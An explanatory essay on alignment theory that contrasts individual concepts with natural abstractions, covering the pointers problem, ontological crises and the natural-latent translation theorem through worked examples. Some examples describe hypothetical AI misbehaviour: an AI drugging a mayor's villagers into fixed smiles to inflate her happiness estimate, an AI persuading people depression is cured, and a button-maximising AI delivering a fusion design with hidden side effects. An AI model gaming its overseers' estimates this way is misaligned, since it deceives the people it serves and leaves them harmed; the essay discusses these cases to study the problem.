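# Natural abstractions and individual concepts: which concepts should an AI learn to value?

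## The question and the two senses of "concept"

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. People want things to happen to trees, cars and other people, and hardly ever to molecules, so an AI has to work out what words like "tree" mean before it can do what they want. Alignment researchers use the word "concept" in two senses. They may mean an idea inside one mind, such as one person's idea of a tree, or a pattern in the world that many different minds could discover, which they often call a natural abstraction.

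Suppose a woman who owns some land asks an AI to protect the trees on it. One reading is that the AI should protect whatever her own idea of a tree picks out, which may include the palms by the beach road but not the hazel she cuts to the ground every few years. The other is that it should protect whatever fits a pattern that botanists, aliens and machines could all find by studying the Earth, even if the resulting classification of palms or hazel differs from hers. Both readings tell the AI to protect the oak outside her window, and most of the time nobody would notice a difference. The question here is which reading an AI should follow when they differ, and stating it precisely requires a few technical terms.

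### What an agent's picture of the world contains

In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a person, an animal or an AI. Its *world-model* is the internal model it uses to predict what it will observe and what its actions will do. The landowner uses hers to predict that the oak will still be standing after lunch, will drop its leaves in autumn, and will fall if she saws through the trunk. An AI that can plan has a world-model too, but if the AI is a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that training adjusts), nobody can read its world-model just by opening the file.

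*Observations* are what reaches the agent through its senses or sensors. For the landowner they are patterns of light on the retina and vibrations in the ear, and for the AI they may be the pixel values from a camera. The agent infers the tree from these observations. A quantity that an agent infers and never observes directly is a *latent variable*. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth counts atoms as latent variables too. A video of a tree does not contain the positions of its atoms, and even a perfect reasoner could not work them out from the footage.

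A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the inference goes. Let the latent variable be whether the oak is alive. Before she looks out of the window in June, the landowner gives this a probability of 90%. A living oak looks bare in June 5% of the time, say because caterpillars have stripped it, and a dead one looks bare 98% of the time. She looks, and the branches are bare. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

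P(alive | bare) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.31.

So after one glance, her probability falls from 90% to 31%, and she is still unsure. A *Bayesian* agent is an idealised agent that always revises its probabilities in this way. Researchers use it as a simplified model of a person, without claiming that people do this calculation in their heads.

"Tree" itself works as a latent variable in much the same way. Bark, leaves, wood and roots tend to occur together. An agent that has noticed this can see bark over a wall and expect roots at the bottom, without keeping a record of every tree it has seen. The essay *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) describes the gain as both generalisation and compression. The agent stores one compact structure instead of a long list of examples, and can use it to make correct predictions about new trees.

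A *utility function* represents what the agent wants by giving each possible state of the world a number, higher for states the agent prefers. An agent that is unsure which state it is in chooses the action with the highest *expected* utility, the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each state. If the landowner's utility is 1 when the oak is alive and 0 when it is dead, her expected utility after glancing out of the window is 0.31.

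But she cares about the true value, which is either 1 or 0. Suppose the oak is dead and a neighbour secretly wires plastic leaves to it before she looks. If living oaks look leafy in June 95% of the time and dead ones 2% of the time, her probability that the tree is alive rises to more than 99%. Her expected utility rises too, though the oak is still dead. She wanted the tree to be alive, and whether it is alive is a latent variable in her world-model. A utility function that took only her observations as input would rate the plastic leaves as highly as real ones that looked the same.

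The last basic term is *ontology*, the set of things and variables that a world-model uses to describe the world. Two agents can have different ontologies and still predict the same observations. For instance, quaking aspens often send up many trunks from a single root system. The landowner's ontology has forty trees, while another agent's may have one organism with forty stems, and the two agents could still agree about every future photograph of the grove. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two Bayesian agents who have come to agree completely in their predictions, but whose models may contain different latent variables. They ask under what conditions one agent can be certain that its own latent variables are a function of the other's, so that anyone who knew the values of the second agent's variables could work out the first agent's.

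### The two senses

With these terms the two senses of "concept" take a sentence each.

An **individual concept** is a latent variable in one particular agent's world-model.

A **natural abstraction** is a summary of part of the world, singled out by the world's structure whether or not any agent tracks it.

The landowner's idea of a tree is an individual concept. Her experience determined what it includes, and it would vanish with her. If the AI's world-model has a variable that plays a similar role, the AI has its own individual concept of a tree, and whether the two concepts match is a factual question about the two minds. A natural abstraction of trees, if there is one, belongs to neither mind. It consists of the features that trees on Earth share and that make one tree informative about the next, and those features existed long before anyone had a word for them.

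Each can occur without the other. Some people have an individual concept of a ghost, and engineers have one of a perpetual motion machine, but as far as anyone knows, nothing in the world matches either concept. Philosophers call the thing or pattern that a concept is about its *referent*; the concept of a ghost probably has none. Conversely, the total energy of a box of gas is useful to any observer who wants to predict the gas, even one who has no concept of energy yet. Collisions between the molecules magnify every small uncertainty about their motion, until almost the only facts useful for prediction are the energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. *The Plan*, Wentworth and David Lorell's 2025 account of their research programme, stresses that this is a property of the gas, whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence. Gases already had this property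 before there were physicists, when no one on Earth had an individual concept of energy.

The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which connects the two senses, is that the world has such summaries and that a wide range of minds come to use the same ones. If it holds for trees, the landowner's and the AI's individual concepts have roughly the same referent, and the two readings of her request are nearly equivalent. If it fails for trees, the readings may differ greatly. The hypothesis is substantive only because the two senses are distinct. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth says that abstraction is "mostly about the structure of the world". He wants to keep the question of how a system organises itself internally separate, so that there is a real claim to make when the internal organisation turns out to reflect the abstractions outside.

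Writers in the field use "concept" in different senses. *A Test Suite for Concepts* reserves the word for the first sense, an idea in the mind of a human, an alien or an AI, and says that a concept "binds to reality" when it gives the agent solid predictive power. Other writers say "the concept of a tree" and mean the pattern. *The Plan* names two approaches to research, one starting from each sense. The "territory-first" approach looks for properties of physical systems that make one summary of them uniquely suitable, as in the gas example. The "mind-first" approach trains neural networks on real-world data, examines their internal representations, and looks for what different networks have in common. Both approaches aim to find natural abstractions, but the mind-first approach does so by studying the networks' individual concepts.

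### Why the difference matters for an AI

An AI that divides up the world as its users do can follow either reading and act the same way. An AI that predicts the world much better than its users has less reason to divide it up as they do. *Some thoughts on human abstractions* considers a network that predicts the next frames from a camera. Some facts that people do not understand will help it predict, so we should expect the network to learn them. It could then distinguish actual trees from things that only look like trees to people, and it would be very hard to find the variable inside it that stands for "actually a tree". Asking for real trees in plain English does not solve this problem, because the network's understanding of the word "tree" may follow either that variable or the one for "looks like a tree to people".

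The owner of the aspen grove has asked the AI to protect her trees, and a road crew wants to fell thirty-nine of the forty trunks. An AI that thinks in root systems may see little reason to object, because the organism survives the felling and can send up new stems. To the landowner, though, thirty-nine trees would be dead. This is an *ontology mismatch*, because her values refer to a variable, the individual trunk as a tree, that the AI's world-model lacks.

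On the first reading of her request, the AI has to recover a variable from her world-model and work out what that variable corresponds to in its own model. *The Pointers Problem* explains that an AI planning with the human's world-model takes over the human's mistaken predictions along with the human's concepts, but if it plans with its own model, the variables that the human's values depend on may not be defined there. Wentworth calls the general difficulty of saying what in the world, or in another agent's model, corresponds to the latent variables that a person's values are about "the pointers problem".

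On the second reading, the AI doesn't have to adopt her mistakes, but it has to find out which patterns the world contains and which of them she meant. The trunk and the root system both seem like reasonable candidates, and a botanist could give her good reasons to be interested in either. Felling the thirty-nine trunks is harmless if she meant the root system but a disaster if she meant the trunks.

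The ambiguity of "tree" matters little for one grove of aspens. But "happiness" is ambiguous in the same way, and people also want an AI to care about whether others are happy, free or honestly treated. An AI might care about whatever fits one person's idea of happiness, or about some pattern in the world that any careful observer of people would find, if there is one.

### Where the question comes from

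Philosophers have long argued about whether the world is naturally divided into kinds. Alignment researchers study a recent version of the question, which owes most of its present form to Wentworth. In 2020 he published a series of posts on abstraction, whose central idea is that distant parts of a system usually affect one another only through a few summary quantities. *The Pointers Problem* followed the same year and called its subject "the primary conceptual barrier to alignment right now". In April 2021 he announced a project to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. He hoped it would produce something like a thermometer for abstractions, an algorithm that could take any environment and list its abstractions in a standard form.

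No such instrument exists yet. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) reviewed the work up to that point. It separated the hypothesis that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from a second one about the right mathematical description of those abstractions. It also gave formal proofs of several of the theoretical results and criticised both the progress so far and its relevance to alignment. Wentworth and Lorell spent most of 2023 and 2024 on natural latents, their mathematical candidate for a natural abstraction. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) explains a natural latent informally as a variable that captures "all and only" the information that the parts of a system share. The formal paper on translation between two agents came out in September 2025, after their main effort had moved on. *The Plan* calls natural latents a major foothold and says that the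 search for the next one is wide open.

The programme is small. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that it has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. Most of the programme's work has also been on easy examples. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, whose author was learning the theory in 2026, criticises Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly using gases, dogs, teacups and trees, and very rarely discussing concepts like friendship, loyalty or goodness, although much of the discussion around their work is about human values of that kind. The essay's own test cases range from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness.

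## Concepts as latent variables in one agent's world-model

The landowner's idea of a tree is a latent variable in her world-model. The model has variables X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ. A few of them are observations, such as the colours that reach her eye. The others are latent, such as whether the oak is alive, how far its roots spread, and whether caterpillars have eaten its leaves. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, so there is an arrow from caterpillars to bare branches and none in the opposite direction. For each variable, the model gives the probability of every value it could take, given the values of its direct causes. Statisticians call this a causal model. An individual concept is one of the latent variables in such a model, and its content consists of its links to the other variables.

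Under this definition, an agent whose model has no variable with similar links lacks the landowner's concept, even if it uses the same word. The concept is the variable (whether the oak is alive), not her estimate of it, such as the 31% she arrived at in June.

### An agent that values what it cannot observe

The agent in *The Pointers Problem*, which stands in for a person, has a causal model of this kind and a utility function u. It chooses the action a with the highest value of

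E[u(X) | do(a)].

This is the expected utility of a, calculated with the agent's own model. The "do" means that the agent counts only the effects of its action. For example, leaves are normally a sign that a tree is alive, but the agent should not expect to revive a dead oak by wiring plastic leaves to it. To keep the agent simple, Wentworth also assumes a clean boundary between it and everything else. This leaves out the puzzles that arise because real people are part of the world they model.

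The inputs to u are mostly latent variables, such as the condition of trees, cars and other people. This idea is older than the post. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes defining an AI's utility function over a model of the environment that the AI has to learn. The paper acknowledges that this is awkward, because the designer has to write the utility function before the model exists. It suggests writing descriptions that will match the right objects once the AI has learned about them.

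A person's head is far smaller than the world it models, so nobody can keep an up-to-date value for every variable. Programmers get around this kind of limit with lazy evaluation, which lets a short program define an infinite list, such as all the even numbers, and compute an entry only when another part of the program needs it. Wentworth gives his agent a lazy world-model, which stores general rules for producing variables and works out a particular variable only when a decision depends on it.

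An agent can also evaluate its utility function lazily, computing only the terms that its decision depends on. Suppose the landowner's utility is a sum over everyone alive, f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) + …, where Xᵢ is how happy person i is, and she is choosing between two birthday presents for person 3. Only f(X₃) differs between the two choices. The other terms cancel, so she doesn't have to estimate them. Wentworth's own example is a random person in Mumbai, whose happiness he values but never needs to think about, because none of his actions affects it in a way he could predict.

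An agent like this can therefore value people it will never think about. Nobody could discover this by watching it, though, because its choices depend only on the terms that differ between its options. Someone who cared only about the people around her would buy the same presents. The neglected terms may matter a great deal for an AI acting on the landowner's behalf, because if the AI can change living conditions in Mumbai, those terms will differ between some of its options.

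The agent may also never learn whether it got what it wanted. Wentworth imagines paying someone to etch our names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. We would care whether the names were really there, but if a technician removed the plaque at the last minute, we might never find out.

### The happiness of ghosts

These features of the model lead to a conflict. People value the actual state of things, so plastic leaves on a dead oak do not give the landowner what she wants. But people describe what they value in terms from their own world-models. They have wanted things for friends, trees and villages since long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. Those terms may match nothing in the world, because a model with a mistaken variable can still predict well enough for daily life.

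Each of these claims is hard to give up. If people don't value the actual state of things, the plastic leaves count as a success. If values aren't in the terms of a person's model, someone has to state them in terms of physics, and nobody has done that. The remaining option is to suppose that human world-models contain no mistaken objects. AI designers can try to improve the AI's model, but as Wentworth points out, they cannot choose the human's.

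Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are. An AI that respects this has to make the ghosts themselves happy, but ghosts probably don't exist, and the variable for their happiness exists only in her model. If the AI relies on her model instead, it can only raise her estimate of their happiness, which is not what she asked for. He concludes that asking whether such values are "actually being satisfied" is a type error, the programmer's term for giving an operation the wrong kind of input, such as asking for the square root of a word.

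If there are no ghosts, no ghost is unhappy, so the AI has nothing to do for them. Wentworth took the name "pointers" from posts by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, whose 2021 follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, made the example harder to dismiss. Demski imagines a community in which almost everyone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors. They explain honesty, diligence and the duty not to murder relatives in terms of what the ghosts would like. Then one of them learns that ghosts do not exist.

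She could keep all the duties and drop the explanation. She could drop every duty she had explained by ghosts and keep only her other values, such as physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or she could try to sort the values she would have reached anyway from the ones the belief had warped. An AI that could predict her choice would still have a problem, because she does not trust her first reaction and would want to think about it with a clearer head. Demski regards this as the essence of ontology mismatch. She cannot work out from her existing beliefs, in a way she trusts, what should replace the missing variable.

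### Estimate and truth in numbers

Estimates also go wrong about things that certainly exist, such as the oak, and an AI may then raise the estimate instead of the truth. Suppose a mayor wants the hundred people in her village to be happy, and her utility is the number who are. She cannot observe happiness, so she infers it from smiles. If someone is smiling she is 90% confident that the person is happy, and if someone is not smiling she puts the probability at 10%. Half the village is smiling, so her expected utility is

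50 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1 = 50.

Assume her rule is accurate, so that 50 people really are happy and 45 of those are smiling.

Her AI has two plans. It can inject everyone with a drug that fixes the face in a smile and has no other effect, or it can repair the houses of twenty unhappy people, which would make them happy. After the repairs, 70 people would be happy. Nine in ten happy people smile and one in ten unhappy people do, so about 66 would be smiling, and the mayor's expected utility would become 66 × 0.9 + 34 × 0.1 = 62.8.

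| | People smiling | Mayor's expected utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Injections | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| Repairs | 66 | 62.8 | 70 |

An AI that maximises the mayor's estimate of utility, which she calculates from the smiles she sees, will choose the injections over the repairs. The injections raise her estimate by 40 but don't raise the true utility. The repairs raise the true utility by 20 but raise her estimate by less than 13.

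Her rule about smiles was accurate until the AI interfered with it. If she knew about the drug, she would learn nothing from smiles and her estimate would go back to 50. This suggests that the AI should describe its plans and let her judge those, rather than the results she sees. In her model the injections lead to 50 happy people and the repairs to 70, so she would choose the repairs.

Wentworth argues that people cannot meet the demands of this remedy. The mayor would have to foresee everything a plan leads to, using an accurate model that can represent the plan. Premodern people, for example, may have had no variable for genetic engineering, in which case they could not have judged a plan that relied on it.

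When plans are too complicated, people again have to judge by appearances. In his example, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of those worlds include a genocide in an obscure country, but the viewers mostly fail to notice it and rank a world lower only when its mass graves have reached the news. The AI may learn from these rankings that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

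We can fill in the last column of the table only because there is a fact about how many villagers are happy, and because the mayor and whoever does the counting mean the same thing by "happy". Nobody could fill it in for the ghosts. Wentworth likewise says of the genocide that an estimate can be wrong only to the extent that there is a real value to compare it with.

### Translating values into another model

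To fill in the column in general, we would have to solve the pointers problem. Wentworth states it precisely as the problem of finding which functions of which variables outside the person's model, if any, correspond to her latent variables. He adds that we also need a definition of "correspond" that could serve as an objective for an AI.

Nine years earlier, de Blanc (2011) had posed a similar problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, for a single agent that replaces its own model. In one example, an agent knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, the goal loses its input. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

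Defining the goal over observations alone would avoid the crisis, because the agent's sensors stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the environment, and any signal the agent receives is only a proxy for those effects.

He proposes a translation instead. Let U be the utility function on the states of the old model, and let φ map each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. Applying φ and then U gives a utility for every state of the new model. To choose φ, he looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. If we translate a state into the other model, predict the result of an action there and translate the result back, we should get nearly the same prediction as we would in the original model.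 The two models should also agree about what the agent will see.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs of his search matched each end, and the cell next to it, to their old counterparts. It split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old inner cells, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. Under this map, the right end keeps a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, which is the answer most people would give.

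But the agent can see the right end. The inner cells look the same from inside, so which of them it occupies is a latent variable. Suppose its goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left. The same map gives the second cell of the longer corridor a utility of 1 and the middle cell a utility of about 0.5. An agent certain that it was in the middle cell would count its goal as about half achieved, because the old goal does not settle whether that cell qualifies.

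De Blanc called his method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. An AI that serves a person also has a harder job than his agent, which has both models available. The AI has to infer the person's model from her behaviour, or perhaps from her brain.

A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* noted its similarity to de Blanc's paper and suggested a possible approach to a solution. People learn, so they never have one fixed world-model. We could describe a person as having a loose picture of the world, which she never gives up, and many detailed hypotheses about what the world is really like. Her utility function would be written in terms of the loose picture, and each hypothesis would come with its own translation into that picture, so her utility would be defined whichever hypothesis turned out to be true. The loose picture has to leave room for many possible worlds, so this approach would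 not help someone whose loose picture already contained ghosts.

### Convenient tools and commitments to existence

Demski uses the example of depression to explain why a mind would contain a variable that matches nothing, and he bases his explanation on the reasons for having latent variables at all.

Low mood, poor sleep, tiredness, loss of appetite and loss of interest often occur together. We can model these five symptoms by linking each one to every other, which takes ten links, or by linking each one only to a sixth, hidden variable called depression, which takes five. If each symptom is either present or absent, a full table of probabilities for the 32 possible combinations needs 31 separate numbers. The model with the hidden variable needs 11, one for how common depression is and two for each symptom (its probability with depression and without).

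Demski lists practical reasons for preferring such a model: it fits the data at least as well, is shorter to describe, and takes less computation, or at least a tolerable amount. He suspects that the brain evolved under similar criteria. A model can meet all of these criteria even if one of its hidden variables doesn't stand for any single thing.

Taken literally, however, the hidden variable adds a fact to the world that could in principle be present or absent whatever the symptoms are. We could then ask whether only one of two patients with identical symptoms is depressed. This question doesn't arise in the model with ten links. According to Demski, many psychologists think depression is a set of phenomena that strongly reinforce one another. For example, poor sleep might cause tiredness, which might make it harder to do anything enjoyable, without a single cause underlying all the symptoms.

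People can adopt a variable because it is convenient and then come to care about its value, as when they want to get rid of depression. Demski asks us to suppose that an AI has only a detailed model, which contains every symptom and every link between them and has too many parts for humans to hold in mind. The AI ought to be better than people at treating depression, but its model has no variable for depression, which is what they asked it to remove.

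The AI could try to convince people that depression has been cured, which would repeat the problem with the injections. It could adopt the human model, but would then lose the advantage that made it useful. Wentworth prefers to find the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objects that even the best translation may be bad, and that the AI should then fail gracefully instead of acting on it. He would rather have the AI use models that people believe track what they care about.

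Some doubtful variables turn out to be sound. In the late nineteenth century, Ludwig Boltzmann explained heat through the statistics of atoms. The scientific establishment rejected his position, and one of the main complaints was that he had introduced "metaphysical" entities that nobody could observe directly (Stern, 2013, *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses*). In 1905, Einstein published a mathematical account of Brownian motion, the visible jitter of tiny particles in a fluid, which made sense only under the statistical theory. Nobody in 1890 could have told that atoms were real just by inspecting Boltzmann's equations.

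### If people have no utility function

All of this assumes that people have utility functions, which one commenter on Demski's post denied. The objection comes from shard theory, an account of how values form in agents that learn from rewards. *Is Strong Coherence Anti-Natural?* describes a value shard as a habit of thought learned from similar past rewards, which becomes more active in situations like those where the agent received them.

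On this view, a person is a collection of separate influences on decisions. One makes the person more inclined to buy ice cream, another to protect the family, and a few may take ghosts as an input. When the person learns that there are no ghosts, that input becomes "false" everywhere and those few influences stop affecting decisions. The influences that never depended on ghosts continue as before. The commenter granted that one could invent a mind in which most values rest on a single variable that would fail in this way, but was not very worried by the possibility.

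In his reply, Demski said that he does not like utility functions either, because it is unclear what their input should be. Nobody has settled on a low-level description of the universe that could fill that role. He suggested representing what an agent wants by the expected values it assigns, without asking which utility function they come from.

Demski addressed whether losing a variable does much harm in the discussion under Wentworth's post, after another reader asked what was so bad about there being no ghosts. He said the real worry was that almost nothing people value is "real" in the strict sense of appearing in a fundamental description of the world. An AI might then predict the world accurately with quite different concepts, and its model would lack most of the variables people care about. The reader thought this far too sceptical, since people can want more tables without tables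 being fundamental, and an AI could work out what concepts people have, adjust them in ways people would endorse, and use those. Demski agreed, and said the problem was with AI designs that don't do this.

The commenter seems to be right about people. Someone who stops believing in ghosts can still love her family, and only an unusual mind would lose all its values at once. But the objection is much weaker for an AI that has to act on her behalf. An influence that favours protecting her family takes "family" as an input, which is also a latent variable. If she has a hundred separate influences, the AI has to find a hundred sets of inputs. Wentworth replied similarly to another critic. He accepted that people's preferences probably leave some pairs of options unranked, but pointed out that an incomplete ranking is still a function of latent variables.

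### Having a match and being able to point to it

Another dispute under Wentworth's post began when a commenter suggested that a capable AI will understand English. The commenter argued that the AI will know very well what people mean by their words, so we can find the variable in its model that matches our concept by describing the concept in a sentence. We would still have to make the AI care about that variable, a separate task that the commenter proposed calling the "motivation problem".

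Wentworth replied that he needs the AI to do what he means, not just know what he means. Suppose developers train an AI to maximise how often he presses a button, and he promises to press it if the AI designs a fusion power generator. The AI may understand the request perfectly and still give him a design with side effects that he is unlikely to notice until he has pressed the button.

In this case the AI has a variable for what he means, but he needs to know which one it is, or have some other way of singling it out, before he can build a training signal around it. Wentworth therefore treats the existence of a match as one part of the pointers problem. A match makes pointing possible in principle, though somebody still has to work out how to do it. Without one, as with ghosts, there is presumably nothing to point to. Another participant doubted that shared words guarantee even a match. The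 AI's concept of a fusion generator might include only the most efficient way of achieving fusion, while the user's includes safety precautions.

The first commenter then imagined an alien who, after a long conversation, agrees completely with you about what human happiness is but does not care about it at all. That looks like a different problem from that of a child who believes in ghosts. What counts as a pointer would also depend on the listener. An English phrase is enough for an alien that obeys every command it understands. A second alien might learn from a few labelled examples, and a third might acquire human values only if a surgeon operated on the right cluster of neurons.

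Wentworth answered that each of these cases involves the same task of making sure that the phrase, the examples or the neurons pick out the intended thing and nothing else. He treats getting the AI to follow the specification as a separate problem.

They did not settle where one problem ends and the next begins, but the separation matters for judging evidence. Finding a variable inside the mayor's AI that behaves like her concept of happiness would be evidence of a match. To point to that variable, researchers would also have to tell it apart from the variable for smiling, and the two agree for 90 of the 100 villagers before the AI acts.

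## Abstractions that exist whether or not anyone tracks them

Most of what happens inside an object makes no difference anywhere else. In the iron gear of a water mill, each atom's vibration affects only its neighbours and is soon lost among the vibrations of other atoms. The speed at which the gear turns, however, determines how fast the next gear turns and, in the end, how much flour the mill produces. This speed can also be measured at any part of the gear, so someone who can see a single tooth through a crack in the housing can time it and work out how fast the far side is moving.

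The wheel's speed stands out because it matters to things far away and because many parts carry information about it. Both would still be true if the wheel kept turning with nobody watching. Wentworth has used each property to define natural abstractions.

Wentworth first studied which information survives over long distances. His 2021 telephone theorem is named after the children's game in which each player whispers to the next what they have just heard. It concerns a chain of variables, each of which depends on the start of the chain only through the variable before it, so information about the start can never increase along the chain. Suppose the message is a single yes or no, and each player passes on the wrong answer 10% of the time. After twenty players, the answer is right 50.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. According to the theorem, the only information that survives an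 endless chain is carried by quantities that the links eventually pass on without error, such as the total energy of an isolated gas from one moment to the next. In their 2023 review, Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the theorem is about infinite limits, whereas people use abstractions over finite distances, and Wentworth agreed. He and Lorell next turned to natural latents, a formulation that works much better with approximation.

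### Mediation and redundancy

Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system, such as two distant patches of the gear, and let Λ be a variable that might summarise what they have in common. Λ is a natural latent over X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions.

*Mediation* means that the parts are independent of each other once we know Λ:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × P[X₂ | Λ].

We can learn a lot about one patch of a gear by watching another, until we know the gear's speed and current angle. After that, the leftover jiggling of one patch gives us practically no information about the other.

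*Redundancy* means that we can work out Λ from either part alone. In other words, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Mediation and redundancy are each easy to satisfy alone but hard to satisfy together. A complete description of both patches satisfies mediation, because someone who has it can learn nothing more about one patch from the other. A constant, such as the number 7, is trivially redundant, because it can be determined from either patch alone. To satisfy both conditions, Λ must include everything the patches share (mediation) and exclude anything that only one of them contains (redundancy).

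Real systems rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow a small error ε, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The mediation error is the information that one part still gives about the other when we know Λ, written I(X₁; X₂ | Λ). The redundancy error is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains when we know only one part, written H(Λ | X₁) or H(Λ | X₂). If all three quantities are at most ε, then Λ is an approximate natural latent.

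Their earlier posts also used a second, looser definition. Roughly, it requires only that each part give the same probabilities for Λ, while the definition above requires each part to determine Λ's value. They published a proof that if a latent of the looser kind exists, so does one of the stricter kind, but one step was invalid and they could not repair it. A note added to *Stochastic natural latent implies deterministic natural latent* announces a new proof a year later.

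### A coin from a mixed bag

Half the coins in a bag land heads 20% of the time, and the other half land heads 80% of the time. Someone draws a coin, flips it ten times, and then flips it ten more times. Let X₁ be the first ten flips, X₂ the second ten, and Λ the coin's bias.

Mediation holds exactly. If we already know that the bias is 80%, seeing nine heads in the first batch doesn't change what we expect from the second. But we learn a lot from those nine heads if we don't know the bias, and we should then expect about eight more in the second batch.

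Redundancy holds approximately. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% coin by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each tail divides them by 4. The prior odds are even, so after one batch the odds are

4^(heads − tails).

Seven heads and three tails give odds of 4⁴, or 256, to 1. Only a batch that splits almost evenly leaves much doubt. Someone who always picks the more likely bias, and guesses at random after five heads and five tails, is wrong about 2% of the time. The remaining uncertainty, H(Λ | X₁), averages about 0.065 bits, down from 1 bit initially.

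The number of flips in a batch makes a large difference:

| Flips per batch | Wrong guesses about the bias | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.72 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 2% | 0.065 |
| 30 | 0.01% | 0.0005 |

The same coin's bias is a very good natural latent over batches of thirty flips and a poor one over single flips. This table has no threshold at which the bias becomes natural. Whether something counts as a natural latent therefore depends on how we divide up the system and how much error we accept.

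### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem makes three assumptions about two agents, Alice and Bob, whose latent variables are Λ_A and Λ_B.

Most importantly, Alice and Bob must already agree on the predictive distribution, meaning that before any flips they assign the same probability to every possible pair of batches. They must also divide what they observe into the same parts, X₁ and X₂. Each agent's latent must mediate between those parts in that agent's own model. Apart from this, Bob's latent can be anything.

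Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that Λ_A is a function of whatever latent Λ_B Bob uses if and only if Λ_A is a natural latent.

We can see why a natural latent is enough by fixing any value of Bob's latent. His latent mediates, so X₁ and X₂ are then independent, and whatever Alice computes from X₁ is independent of whatever she computes from X₂. But her latent is redundant, so she always gets the same answer from both. If that answer could still vary, her answer from X₁ would tell us about her answer from X₂, and the two would not be independent. Each value of Bob's latent therefore goes with exactly one value of Alice's, so hers is a function of his.

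The converse is quicker to prove. Bob might memorise the first batch and use X₁ as his latent. X₁ mediates, since X₂ gives no further information about flips he already knows. He could equally use X₂. So if Alice's latent has to be a function of every latent Bob might use, it has to be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is the definition of redundancy.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the approximate version with diagrams. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives another proof of the central step in terms of information, where the bound is easy to state:

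H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ_B) + H(Λ_A | X₁) + H(Λ_A | X₂).

The uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent once you know Bob's is at most Bob's mediation error plus Alice's two redundancy errors. If Alice's latent is the bias of our coin and Bob's latent mediates exactly, the bound is 0 + 0.065 + 0.065 = 0.13 bits, so Bob's latent almost determines which coin is on the table, however strange his model is.

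The same step applies even if Alice's variable is redundant without being a mediator. In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example, Carol flips a coin a thousand times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and repeats the exercise. She starts out considering every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She will usually get the same result from both batches, and either batch leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that result. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of a half, which make up 6% of the possibilities. The theorem then implies that the bias determines Carol's result to within about 0.12 bits.

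Any two natural latents over the same parts are functions of each other, so they contain the same information. A natural latent is also the smallest mediator, because any other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant variable, because it determines all the others. Wentworth and Lorell argue from this that different minds should come to use the same natural latents. A mind that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel should favour the smallest sufficient summary, and one that cannot rely on any single input should favour information found in many inputs. They present this argument as an intuition without proving it, and whether trained networks behave this way is an empirical question.

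The theorem also applies to de Blanc's agent, whose goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature no longer had an input once the agent adopted a quantum model. The temperature is close to a natural latent over well-separated chunks of air, since any one chunk is enough to estimate it and, once it is known, the details of one chunk give little further information about another. If the new model makes the same predictions about those chunks, and its latents explain how the chunks are related, then the new latents determine the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell similarly argue that a scientist who builds a theory on natural latents has some assurance that later theories will be able to express them, as general relativity can express Newtonian gravity.

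### An individual concept that is not natural

Suppose Alice tracks the coin's bias, and Bob tracks both the bias and the result of the first flip. Bob's latent has four possible values, one for each combination of bias (20% or 80%) and first flip (heads or tails).

Bob's latent mediates, because once we know the bias, remembering one flip from the first batch does not make the two batches dependent. But it is not redundant, because the second batch gives only a clue to the flip Bob remembers. Someone who sees only the second batch and guesses how that flip landed will be right about 79% of the time.

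Alice's latent can be computed from Bob's by discarding the flip, but Bob's can't be computed from Alice's. If Alice knows that the coin lands heads 80% of the time, she can guess that Bob's flip came up heads, but she will be wrong one time in five. The two agents make identical predictions about all twenty flips, yet Bob has an individual concept that goes beyond the natural abstraction.

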